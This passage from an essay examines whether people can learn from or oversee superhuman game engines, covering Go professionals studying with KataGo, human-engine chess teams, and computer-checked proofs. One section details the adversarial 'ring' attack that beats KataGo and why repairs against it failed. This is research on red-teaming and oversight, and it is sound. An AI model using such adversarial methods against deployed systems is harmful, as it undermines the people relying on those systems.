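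In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the people who have it are keeping it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or haven't taken the trouble to explain it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Physicists can write down how to balance a bicycle, but a rider can't work through the equations before falling off. Collins points out that she could use them if bicycles fell over slowly enough. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, comes from living in a society, and Collins thinks nobody knows how to make it fully explicit.

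A tablebase is already explicit, and its entries follow logically from the rules of chess, so the obstacle is closest to Collins's somatic kind. People can't remember enough or calculate fast enough. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, called the region within both limits the "human window", a term he used in the title of Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*. A tablebase falls outside the window because it requires almost no calculation but far too much memory. The rules of chess fit in a leaflet, but working out the table from them requires far too much calculation. Stiller's supercomputer took five hours for one ending.

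When someone says that a machine's knowledge "cannot be transmitted", they may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

People who call knowledge too complex to learn may mean that nobody has words for it yet. In that case, a new term should make the rule shorter, and people who learn the term should do better on new problems. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a program, CIGOL, that invented such terms. Given two illegal chess positions with the kings on neighbouring squares, it formed a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, then prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent". Adjacency is an old idea, but a program might find a useful relation that no player has named.

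They may instead mean that no short description exists. This claim has to be limited to descriptions that are quick to apply, because the rules of chess are already a short description of any tablebase. To test it, researchers could allow a program more and more rules and measure how many positions the rules get right. If accuracy rises quickly and then levels off near 100%, a short description exists. If each extra rule covers only a few more positions, there is probably no short description using the available concepts. A new concept could still make one possible, so failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

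"Too complex to learn" may also mean that the knowledge takes too long to teach. In that case, students should keep improving for as long as they study, even if they run out of time before mastering the subject. If they stop improving despite good teaching and plenty of practice, lack of time isn't the obstacle. Roycroft's partial mastery fits either explanation, because the summary of his result doesn't show whether he was still improving.

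### Teaching people the rules a program learned

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data. A strong learner also states in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) judges that most modern machine learning, including the Go program AlphaGo, meets only the weak standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for science should aim for the ultra-strong standard, so that scientists don't have to accept discoveries on authority.

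*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people learned from the data alone, a control that the lessons for the four grandmasters lacked. In the study, 43 cognitive science students received a made-up chemistry problem that was a disguised family tree. The hidden rule was the definition of a grandparent. One group of 22 students tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they read the rule that a program had learned from the examples, their average rose to 5.24.

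They may have improved partly because they were taking the test a second time. But the program's rule clearly helped, because a separate group of 21 students who read it before taking any test averaged 4.33, far above the first average of 1.76. That first average leaves out the one student who found the rule alone, but a perfect score from that student would have raised it only to about 2.0.

The experiment shows that people can easily use some rules they struggle to discover. It provides little evidence about rules with no short description, because the students already understood grandparents and the program's rule had only four lines. In another of the paper's experiments, 78 students answered questions about four family relations. Those who could name a relation correctly did better. On "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking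 students to think of a name first did not improve their answers, so the names may have been a sign of understanding rather than its cause. Adding a helper term to shorten a rule didn't generally help either.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a correct explanation could make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, and had a program learn how to win it. The program's rule for winning in two moves uses "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of them.

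An earlier program had learned a different rule for the same situation, which amounts to choosing a move after which no reply can stop you from winning next turn. That rule is true and short, but using it means checking every reply. Counting pairs is much easier because you only have to look at the current board.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and gave them 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. Each set had five questions on winning in one move, five on two moves and five on three. The researchers analysed the 58 people whose scores before training were middling. Half of them learned from positions with the right answers marked, and the other half also saw explanations based on the program's rules.

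| Type of question | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Better than learning without them (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

The researchers explain this with a "cognitive window" much like Michie's. A rule too big for people to absorb does harm, because they learn only part of it. A rule no easier to apply than solving the problem directly does not help. The rule for winning in one move is only to find the winning move, which people would look for anyway. The rule for three moves has seven parts when written out in full.

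Three types of question are too few to locate the edges of such a window. The researchers used participants' written descriptions of their strategies to estimate how large a rule people could absorb, so results from the same study don't test that estimate independently. A further sample of 13 students was too small to be conclusive, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Still, the result for three-move wins is a warning that an entirely correct explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation.

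### Can people manage with a rough rule?

Pessimists can argue from this that a superhuman system's knowledge may be less like the definition of a grandparent than like a tablebase, a vast number of particular cases with no compact pattern behind them. Inspecting the system then wouldn't help people much, and any explanation short enough to remember would be wrong in places.

The best reply is that people rarely need the whole table and may need only a rough rule that is right where it matters. Browne won without playing perfectly. In the ending with queen against two bishops, the second correspondent thought the computer's most useful lesson was that White can win unless Black reaches one fortress, the Lolli position. Players had known about that fortress since the 1760s, but the computer showed that Black has little other hope of saving the game, so a player with the queen should keep trying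 to win instead of agreeing to a draw.

This reply works well when people use the rule to choose their own moves, because a player who wastes five moves can often still win, unless the fifty-move rule leads to a draw. The rule is less reliable for correcting a better system, since someone who follows a rough rule whenever it disagrees with the system can easily overturn more right answers than wrong ones.

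She can still help if she knows exactly where her rule is reliable. Suppose a system correctly judges 95% of 1,000 positions as wins or draws. Twenty of the positions involve a fortress she understands perfectly, and the system misjudges ten of those. If she overrides it only in those 20 positions, she corrects ten of its 50 errors and adds none, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. In the override formula, her h is only 0.2 but her f is zero, so a little exact knowledge helps her more here than a rough grasp of the whole subject.

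Exceptions can be hard to recognise. In one version of the Lolli fortress, according to the second correspondent, Black can hold the draw if it is White's turn, but if all the pieces are moved one file across, White wins whoever is to move. Someone who remembers only the general shape of the fortress will get one of those positions wrong. With a tablebase, a teacher can at least test a rule on every position and list the exceptions, but nobody can do that for a rule about when to distrust a medical recommendation.

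## What professional Go players learned from AI

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for almost ten years, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts had an hour with its solutions. The records of the Go players' official games are open to anyone and show how their play changed.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Corners are the easiest places to enclose, so games usually begin there, often with joseki, standard sequences developed over centuries that leave both sides about equal. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, using tactics that professionals found unorthodox. Strong programs that anyone could run at home followed in 2017, and many professionals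 now analyse their games with a program called KataGo.

### What appears on the screen

When a player enters a position into KataGo, it shows a recommended move, the chance of winning, the expected margin in points and the likely next moves. The player can also try a different move and see how much worse the program rates it. The Korean newspaper 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo) reports in *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* that professionals call the recommended move the "blue spot" and organise their study around it. The program doesn't explain its recommendations, so players have to work out the reasons themselves.

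*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how, before AI, players went over the moves of leading professionals and discussed them with one another. A player can ask a strong teacher what a move is for, but KataGo can only show what happens if the player plays somewhere else. The four grandmasters had less than that, because they could not try their own moves against AlphaZero.

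Winning chances can mislead in the opening. White receives bonus points, called komi, because Black moves first. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (tuesdaybornwhale, 2025) reports that on an empty board a home computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at the start of a game. Late in a game that one side is clearly winning, a point may be worth almost nothing.

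### Better moves, by the engine's count

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose its own move in the same position, and the score was based on the difference between each move's chance of winning. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the human's gives 49%, the human scores 100 − (52 − 49) = 97. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

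The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. After AI arrived, players made these new moves earlier in the game. The new moves also improved by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. Before AI, new moves scored about 0.6 points less than other moves, and afterwards they scored only about 0.1 less.

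Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019 with the recommendations of an AI program. Before February 2017, when the program Leela became public, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. That loss then fell by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%. Players matched the program's first choice more often, made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistakes were smaller. The gains were larger early in the game and among younger players. Professionals at all skill levels improved, but the less skilled gained more than the best.

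Professionals may not consult a program during official matches, so they must have played the better moves from their own knowledge. Neither study has a comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but a sudden improvement after decades of little change makes other explanations less likely.

The gains are modest in points of territory. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an extra 0.6 percentage points a move adds up to about 18 percentage points. By tuesdaybornwhale's estimate, a one-point mistake early in the game lowers a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, so each player saves perhaps one or two points of territory. By comparison, the two-stone head start with which the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo in July 2026 was worth about 18 points of territory.

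Both studies, like the chess study, score moves by comparing them with an engine's. A player who copies the engine's top choice gets the highest score even if she can't explain the move. The grandmasters in the chess study at least had to write down their reasoning, which official Go games don't record.

### Fewer ways to open the game

In *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the same team measured changes in the joseki themselves, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a joseki as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and judged its quality by how evenly it left the two sides' winning chances, again according to an AI program.

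Professionals dropped their favourite patterns within a few years. The most common pattern of the AI period had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. The new patterns were also much better balanced by the engine's measure. But players converged on a few of them. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8% to 13% for 15 years, rose to as much as 37%.

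Another measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of every pattern's share. It rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to 0.05, the value for 20.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better at working out what the AI's moves mean and how to continue after them, which the program doesn't explain. That is plausible, but a player can also adopt a pattern because rivals use it. Weaker professionals improved more in move quality, which doesn't contradict this result because they had more mistakes to remove.

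Convergence on the engine's moves also makes its errors harder to notice. If the engine overrated a pattern, most professionals would play it, and a study that used a similar engine would score them highly for doing so.

Games could become new sooner while openings became less varied, since Shin and colleagues looked at the whole board and Choi and colleagues at single corners. A board can be new even if every corner on it is standard. With only 20 patterns to choose from in each of four corners, players could still produce 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, more than twice the number of games in the joseki study.

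### Did players improve after move 60?

tuesdaybornwhale, who plays competitively, argues from this difference between boards and corners that professionals have mostly memorised the AI's openings and have not become better where games are decided. A game lasts more than 200 moves, and the first 60 seldom settle it. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

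Shin and colleagues chose to study only the first 60 moves of each game, explaining in a footnote that learning from AI "seems concentrated" there. They cite a 2021 conference paper by three researchers, two of whom also worked on the 2023 study. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper, compared 1.3 million professional moves with an AI's choices in games that averaged 216 moves. According to tuesdaybornwhale, the 2021 paper found improvement only up to move 60. The footnote's wording is weaker and allows for small gains after that.

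The 749,190 moves that Choi and colleagues analysed provide little evidence about play later in the game. The total is exactly 30 times the number of games, so the researchers apparently took 30 moves from each, most likely from the opening.

Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether players had simply memorised good moves, but tuesdaybornwhale finds none of them convincing.

| Moves tested | Result | tuesdaybornwhale's objection |
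|---|---|---|
| The 60% or so that differ from KataGo's first choice | Still improved | Ten or more early moves are often about equally good, and players know many of them |
| Moves 21 to 60, because 99% of games are new by move 21 | Improved up to move 50 | The whole board is new, but the corners are familiar |
| Replies to an opponent who leaves KataGo's first choice | Still improved | The opponent's move is often a well-known alternative |

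The objection about corners is a good one. tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game that by move 7 had reached a position not found in a database of 80,000 games. Yet through move 36, both players had made only moves they already knew for that part of the board. Shin and colleagues assume that memorising the best moves after move 20 would be practically impossible. But in one of his games with KataGo, Shin Jin-seo played through an AI joseki of more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Choi and colleagues add that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later game, as you would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home.

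The same objection weakens a further test, in which Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from AI-versus-AI games to the older part of their database. If players had been copying whole sequences from AI games, fewer of their moves should then have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a player who memorises corner sequences one at a time will still combine them in ways that no AI game in the database contains.

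The tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a player repeats the engine's first choices for the whole board from memory. They don't rule out that players memorised hundreds of local sequences, called joseki. Using these still takes some judgement, because a player has to choose a joseki that suits the stones in the other corners. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement comes from choosing joseki well.

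tuesdaybornwhale's other claim, that professionals learned nothing useful for the rest of the game, is harder to support. One alternative is that the opening simply had the most room for improvement. In the 2021 paper, professionals lost the most winning chance between moves 30 and 60. tuesdaybornwhale answers that this is partly an illusion, because a one-point mistake costs far more winning chance in an even opening than in a game that is nearly decided. But then the same illusion would hide improvement later in the game. Suppose a professional now saves one point of territory before move 60 and another after move 150. The first saving might show up as 15 percentage points and the second as one or two, or none.

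A large improvement in the middle game should still have been visible, since many games stay close for a long time. Professionals most likely improved a good deal in the opening and less afterwards, though these studies can't measure the later improvement well. Counting points of territory instead of winning chances would help.

### Harder positions in the middle game

Players might also have improved without making fewer mistakes, if they now get into positions where mistakes are easier to make. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for this in professional games from 1980 to 2026 in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026). They used KataGo to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, then added a stone at random and noted which groups of stones and unsettled areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a network,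 with stronger links between areas that were closer together and affected each other more. Their measure of "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of links, which is high when many areas depend on one another and one move can affect several fights at once.

Professionals played with more tension after 2016 than before, nearly as much as the program Leela Zero. They did not just copy the simple habits of engines. For example, some engines in the study often play far from the previous move, whereas modern professionals play slightly closer to it than their predecessors did.

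Random moves produce the most tension for much of the game, and beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, so higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. The rise in tension started after 2008, before AlphaGo, when programs were improving but still far weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues also found that in balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while the error rate of a mixed group of engines seems to stay low.

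An official of the Korea Baduk Association gave Segye Ilbo a less flattering explanation for part of the change. The official said players can't follow the AI's sequences to the end, and when they depart from them, a fight often breaks out in the centre. If so, some of the tension comes from players running out of moves they know. They may still handle such fights better than earlier players would have, but the games alone can't show whether they do, because earlier players rarely faced the same positions.

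### What players and teachers say

Some professionals are sure that the standard has risen. The Korean journalist 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that Lee Sedol called the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo "heaven and earth". Lee, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, may be being modest, but few people are better placed to judge. However, one exceptional player is weak evidence about a whole profession.

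Lee is less happy about how players improve. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he told Michelle Kim in a February 2026 interview for MIT Technology Review. towforce (2026) quotes Kim's article on a chess forum, in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. According to the article, even top players don't understand all of the AI's moves, and one told Kim that it seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Fanatical Futurist's *A Decade After AlphaGo AI Trained Go Players Are All Thinking Alike* (2026) also describes players training to reproduce the AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them.

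Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 aspiring professionals in Seoul, sees the danger mainly for beginners. He told the newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun), in *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, that AI gives the answer so quickly and easily that children may lose the ability to think for themselves. A pupil who relies on it before grasping the basics may end up able to solve only problems he already knows. One trainee, a 17-year-old who has studied Go for 14 years, said that nobody can fully understand the AI and that the important thing is to grasp concepts and apply them. Another, a ten-year-old who had won the junior division of a world youth championship, used AI only to study openings briefly before tournaments.

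Teachers see how their pupils think, which a database of games does not record. But they can easily confuse memorisation with understanding, because pupils who have memorised a move and pupils who understand it both play it immediately, and those who memorised the move may also have memorised an explanation.

### Separating copying from understanding

Players clearly learned something that lasted, which the lessons for the four grandmasters couldn't establish. But the evidence is stronger for some of the four tests of understanding than for others. The only evidence of following is testimony from top players, who say they can follow some of the AI's moves but not all. The game records give fairly good evidence of predicting, since players match the engine's first choice more often than they used to, even if partly from memory. They also give some evidence of applying in the opening, where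 players use local patterns in whole-board positions nobody has seen before, but the evidence for the middle game is weak. They contain no evidence of correcting, because the engine graded every move.

A better experiment would use positions just outside the lines that players know. Researchers could take a joseki that most professionals have learned from KataGo and make two altered versions. In the first, a change, perhaps to a single nearby stone, would make the usual reply lose several points. In the second, an equally noticeable change would leave the usual reply correct. A player who understands the joseki would abandon the usual reply only in the first version, while a player who has only memorised it would give that reply in both or hesitate equally over both.

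Suppose researchers test a player on 100 positions where the usual reply fails and 100 where it still works. If she finds the new best move in 70 of the first group and wrongly abandons the usual reply in 10 of the second, she evidently knows what the reply depends on. A player who abandons it in 40 of each group has noticed only that the positions look strange. The researchers should keep only positions where several engines, each given plenty of time, choose the same best move, and they should count losses in points of territory.

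Researchers could test whether studying with AI produces this understanding by randomly assigning half of the players to study the joseki with KataGo and the other half to spend the same time on a different joseki. A second test a month later would show what the players had retained.

The middle game needs a different comparison. Researchers could give today's professionals positions from little-known games of the 1990s, with as much time for each move as the original players took, and see whose moves lose fewer points. Both groups would face the same positions, so today's players could not look worse merely because modern games are more complicated. They would still have a slight disadvantage, since the original players had been thinking about the position all game.

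To test whether players can correct an AI's mistakes, the researchers could show them recommendations from a deliberately weakened version of KataGo and ask them to accept or replace each one. The researchers could then use the full-strength program to count the errors the players fixed and the good moves they replaced with worse ones. That would give the first real estimates of h and f for Go, but only for mistakes that a stronger program can already detect.

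## Whether people can still find errors in chess and Go engines

The studies of chess grandmasters and Go professionals treated an engine's own choices as the correct answers, so no player could show that the engine was wrong. Game results are a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations. A person has found a real error if they overrule an engine and do better than it would have done alone, or if they beat it repeatedly by steering it into the same mistake.

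### Teams of people and engines

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each player could consult a chess engine. Kasparov called this "advanced chess" and hoped it would combine human planning with play free of blunders. The match ended 3–3.

Freestyle chess soon went further and allowed teams, any number of engines and any kind of consultation. Grandmasters entered the first big online tournament in 2005, but two American amateurs skilled with chess software won it. The chess computer Hydra won the second, and people working with engines won the other six in the series.

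These victories don't show how much the people's own chess judgement contributed. A team with several engines could compare them, and when two disagreed, the team only had to decide which to believe or which line to give more computing time. That depends more on knowing engines than on knowing chess, which may be why amateurs could finish ahead of grandmasters.

The advantage of human-engine teams shrank as engines improved. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that teams would keep a significant lead for much longer, although in 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a good operator with an engine could beat the best engine alone. In a large freestyle tournament that year, an engine finished first and the best human-engine team third. One tournament is weak evidence, but engines have improved a great deal since then. TechSpot puts the engine Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly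 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. A gap that large implies that Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games, though engines and people play each other too rarely for their ratings to be strictly comparable.

### Correspondence chess with an engine on both sides

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Its world championship is therefore the best current evidence on whether a person still adds anything to an engine's play.

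Most games are now draws. According to the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), the share of drawn games rose from 75.0% in the 25th final, which began in 2009, to 93.4% in the 30th, which began in 2017. It fell to 87.5% in the 32nd, but one player lost 13 of his 16 games in that final. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of those losses with Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player may have had to stop for reasons unrelated to chess. At most four of the 120 games he didn't play in had a winner, so about 97% of them were draws. In the next final, which ended in 2025, ten players shared the title.

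Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd ICCF World Championship final, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that players once relied mainly on printed sources. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards finished a 1996 tournament with nine more wins than losses. According to a press article reposted on Slashdot, Edwards now builds a small advantage and nudges his opponent into a position that even the strongest engine can't save. But nobody in the 32nd final won more than two games, and the article says human error sometimes explains the decisive ones. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, one player expected that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move, and another suggested that a player might withdraw.

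Players disagree about whether human judgement still matters. Some say an engine running alone would lose slightly more games than it won against the best correspondence players, particularly because people handle the opening better. A contributor to the forum discussion *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* points to a game that the grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran won with moves the engines had not selected. (NNUE is the type of small, fast neural network that Stockfish now uses.) One game is weak evidence, and a move an engine ranks second may be as good as its first choice.

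High draw rates don't settle the argument either. Stephen Ham, a correspondence grandmaster, says in the same discussion that chess is a draw with best play and that many continuations hold the draw. If so, most overrides, good or bad, leave the result unchanged. Suppose an unassisted engine would draw 98% of its games in a world championship final and lose the other 2%. A person who prevented every loss would raise its score from 49% to 50%. Over a 16-game final, that adds about one-sixth of a point, far too little to notice. The organisers could get better evidence by entering several unassisted engines and comparing their results with the human players' over many tournaments.

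People may still correct engines occasionally in correspondence chess, but they rarely gain much by it because the game tolerates some error. That tolerance also limits the harm when they override a good move by mistake.

### Fortresses

Engines have also had known blind spots that a person could use. One is the fortress, a defence set up by the side with fewer pieces that the opponent cannot break. For example, suppose White has a bishop and one pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. If the bishop travels on squares of the opposite colour to the corner where the pawn would become a queen, Black can draw by keeping the king in and around that corner, because White can't drive it out.

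An engine that judges positions mainly by counting pieces will score this position as a large advantage for White. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because White still has the extra bishop and pawn 20 or 40 moves later. A person can see, without examining the moves one by one, that White can't make progress. Modern engines handle this simple case, but fortresses with many pieces and blocked pawns remained difficult for much longer.

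*Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on making AlphaZero more creative, collects positions that are hard for engines. In one, Black's fortress holds because White's queen has no room to move. In another, Black can postpone checkmate with many delaying moves. An engine has to calculate them all, but a person can see at once that none of them will prevent it.

By 2024 some engines could recognise difficult fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer tournament game in which the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a losing position and drew with Stockfish. The largest model in the paper assigned 92.8% of its weight to the only move that holds the draw and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%. In another game, Leela was on its way to winning several moves before Stockfish rated its own position as worse, even though Stockfish was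 searching hundreds of millions of positions. These selected examples show that one engine can sometimes catch the kind of error in another that people used to catch, but they do not show how often any current engine misjudges a fortress.

Humans have already lost other advantages over engines. In 1994 Pierre Nolot published 11 chess positions chosen to be too hard for the engines of the time, and modern engines solve them almost instantly.

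People can be wrong about fortresses too. Thompson's tablebase refuted the Kling and Horwitz fortress, and an overseer who trusted that fortress might have changed an engine's correct verdict from "win" to "draw".

### KataGo and the ring of stones

The best-documented human victories over a superhuman engine came in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat the engine KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, though it could query KataGo's network to predict replies while searching ahead. The researchers trained it against early versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

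Their first attack made KataGo pass too early when it played without searching ahead, so it lost on a technicality of the computer scoring rules. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped that attack completely. The researchers then trained another program against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and exposed a much more serious weakness.

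A beginner needs only the rule for capturing to see the mistake. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. If the opponent fills all of them, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring doesn't have two eyes, and its liberties are running out, so a human player would see the danger and either capture something or escape. KataGo plays elsewhere, as if the ring were safe. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before it loses the entire ring. An overseer watching that estimate would have no warning until it was too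 late.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacking program's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

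More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games when searching 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware.

The attacking program isn't good at Go. Human amateurs beat it, although it beats an engine that beats professionals.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned to carry out the attack by studying the program's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the same attack against several other top programs.

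Pelrine had learned an idea he could apply in new games, and he could predict how KataGo would respond. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had also learned from example games, but they were trying to learn what a stronger player does well.

### Attempts to repair it

The attack is easy to describe, but training KataGo against it did not fully fix the weakness. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. This gradually made KataGo almost immune to the original attacking program. Wang and colleagues then trained that program further, and it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo that used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

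Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair further and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's usual convolutional network. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups.

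The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers when each repaired program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used rings. The repairs did help, since attackers needed more computing power and some attacks failed when the defender searched deeply. For example, one new attacker beat the program from the nine-round repair 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers also found an attack without rings, in which a late-2023 version of KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and loses the game as a result. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but also became less effective with deeper search.

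The attacks vary in the shape of the ring, its position and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to people and hardly change how difficult the defence is, yet each repaired program could resist the versions it had trained on and still lose to a new one. A person who understands that a large ring can run out of liberties has a more general idea than the engines had, even after training on thousands of examples. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

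No later fix is known to have removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training may be the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against a wider variety of attackers or a population of different players.

### Knowing a weakness without mastering the game

The KataGo case is good evidence that a person can find some of a system's errors without matching its strengths. Pelrine could not have explained most of KataGo's moves, but he didn't need to. Mastery of Go may not even have helped much in finding the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited it.

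But a program found the failure, after a very large number of games, each with a clear winner and loser. Pelrine then worked out the idea from the program's games and turned it into a method. He knew a lot about Go, and a beginner given the same games might have learned nothing from them. Defending is easier than attacking, and Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach novices how to avoid losing a ring.

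Exploiting an error is also different from overseeing a system. Pelrine could steer each game towards a ring, whereas an overseer has to deal with whatever errors come up. Suppose KataGo makes 200 serious mistakes in ordinary games, and only one involves a ring. An overseer who steps in only to save rings would fix 0.5% of its mistakes. If she counted liberties correctly, she would spoil no good moves and so satisfy the condition for useful overrides, but would make almost no difference.

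The same overseer could be very valuable against an opponent who knew about the weakness. The attacking program beats an ordinary KataGo in nearly every game by capturing a ring of stones, but it loses to amateurs who don't fall for this. KataGo should therefore beat it easily with a moderately competent person watching for rings. Researchers could test this by letting amateurs veto KataGo's moves against the attacking program. They could also run the test in ordinary games to see how many good moves the amateurs block.

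The person can help because the weakness is easy to check. A patient player can count a ring's liberties without exceptional skill and tell whether the ring needs saving. By contrast, a grandmaster who knew that AlphaZero sometimes misjudged sacrifices like the one that depends on Black's h-pawn would know which positions to examine, but would still have to work out what to play in them.

Engines may have many weaknesses that no overseer could learn to watch for. For example, an attacking program might win through a 40-move sequence with no describable pattern. Researchers publicise the ring attack partly because people can understand it, so it is a poor guide to how many of an engine's errors people could recognise.

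The evidence supports a limited version of the view that people need to know a system's weaknesses, but don't need to master its strengths, to correct it. Someone must first find the weakness, and people must be able to recognise it and know the right response. They must also update their knowledge as the system changes. A freestyle player's feel for the engines of 2005 would be of little use today, and someone who had learned only the original shape of KataGo's ring might miss the next one.

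## AI proofs that were checked before anyone understood them

Once someone has written a proof in a suitable programming language, a computer can check every step, so mathematicians can know that an AI system's answer is correct without following any of the argument. A Go player who suspects that KataGo has misjudged a position has no such check, and has to play on or consult another engine.

Mathematicians want a proof to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. Hindustan Times points out that for most of history the two came together, because people could check a proof only by following its reasoning.

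The 1976 proof of the four colour theorem separated checking a proof from understanding it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them all. Some mathematicians distrusted a proof they couldn't read, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a different program check the whole argument. Nobody seriously doubts the theorem now, but every known proof still relies on a computer to check a long list of cases.

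### What a Lean check covers

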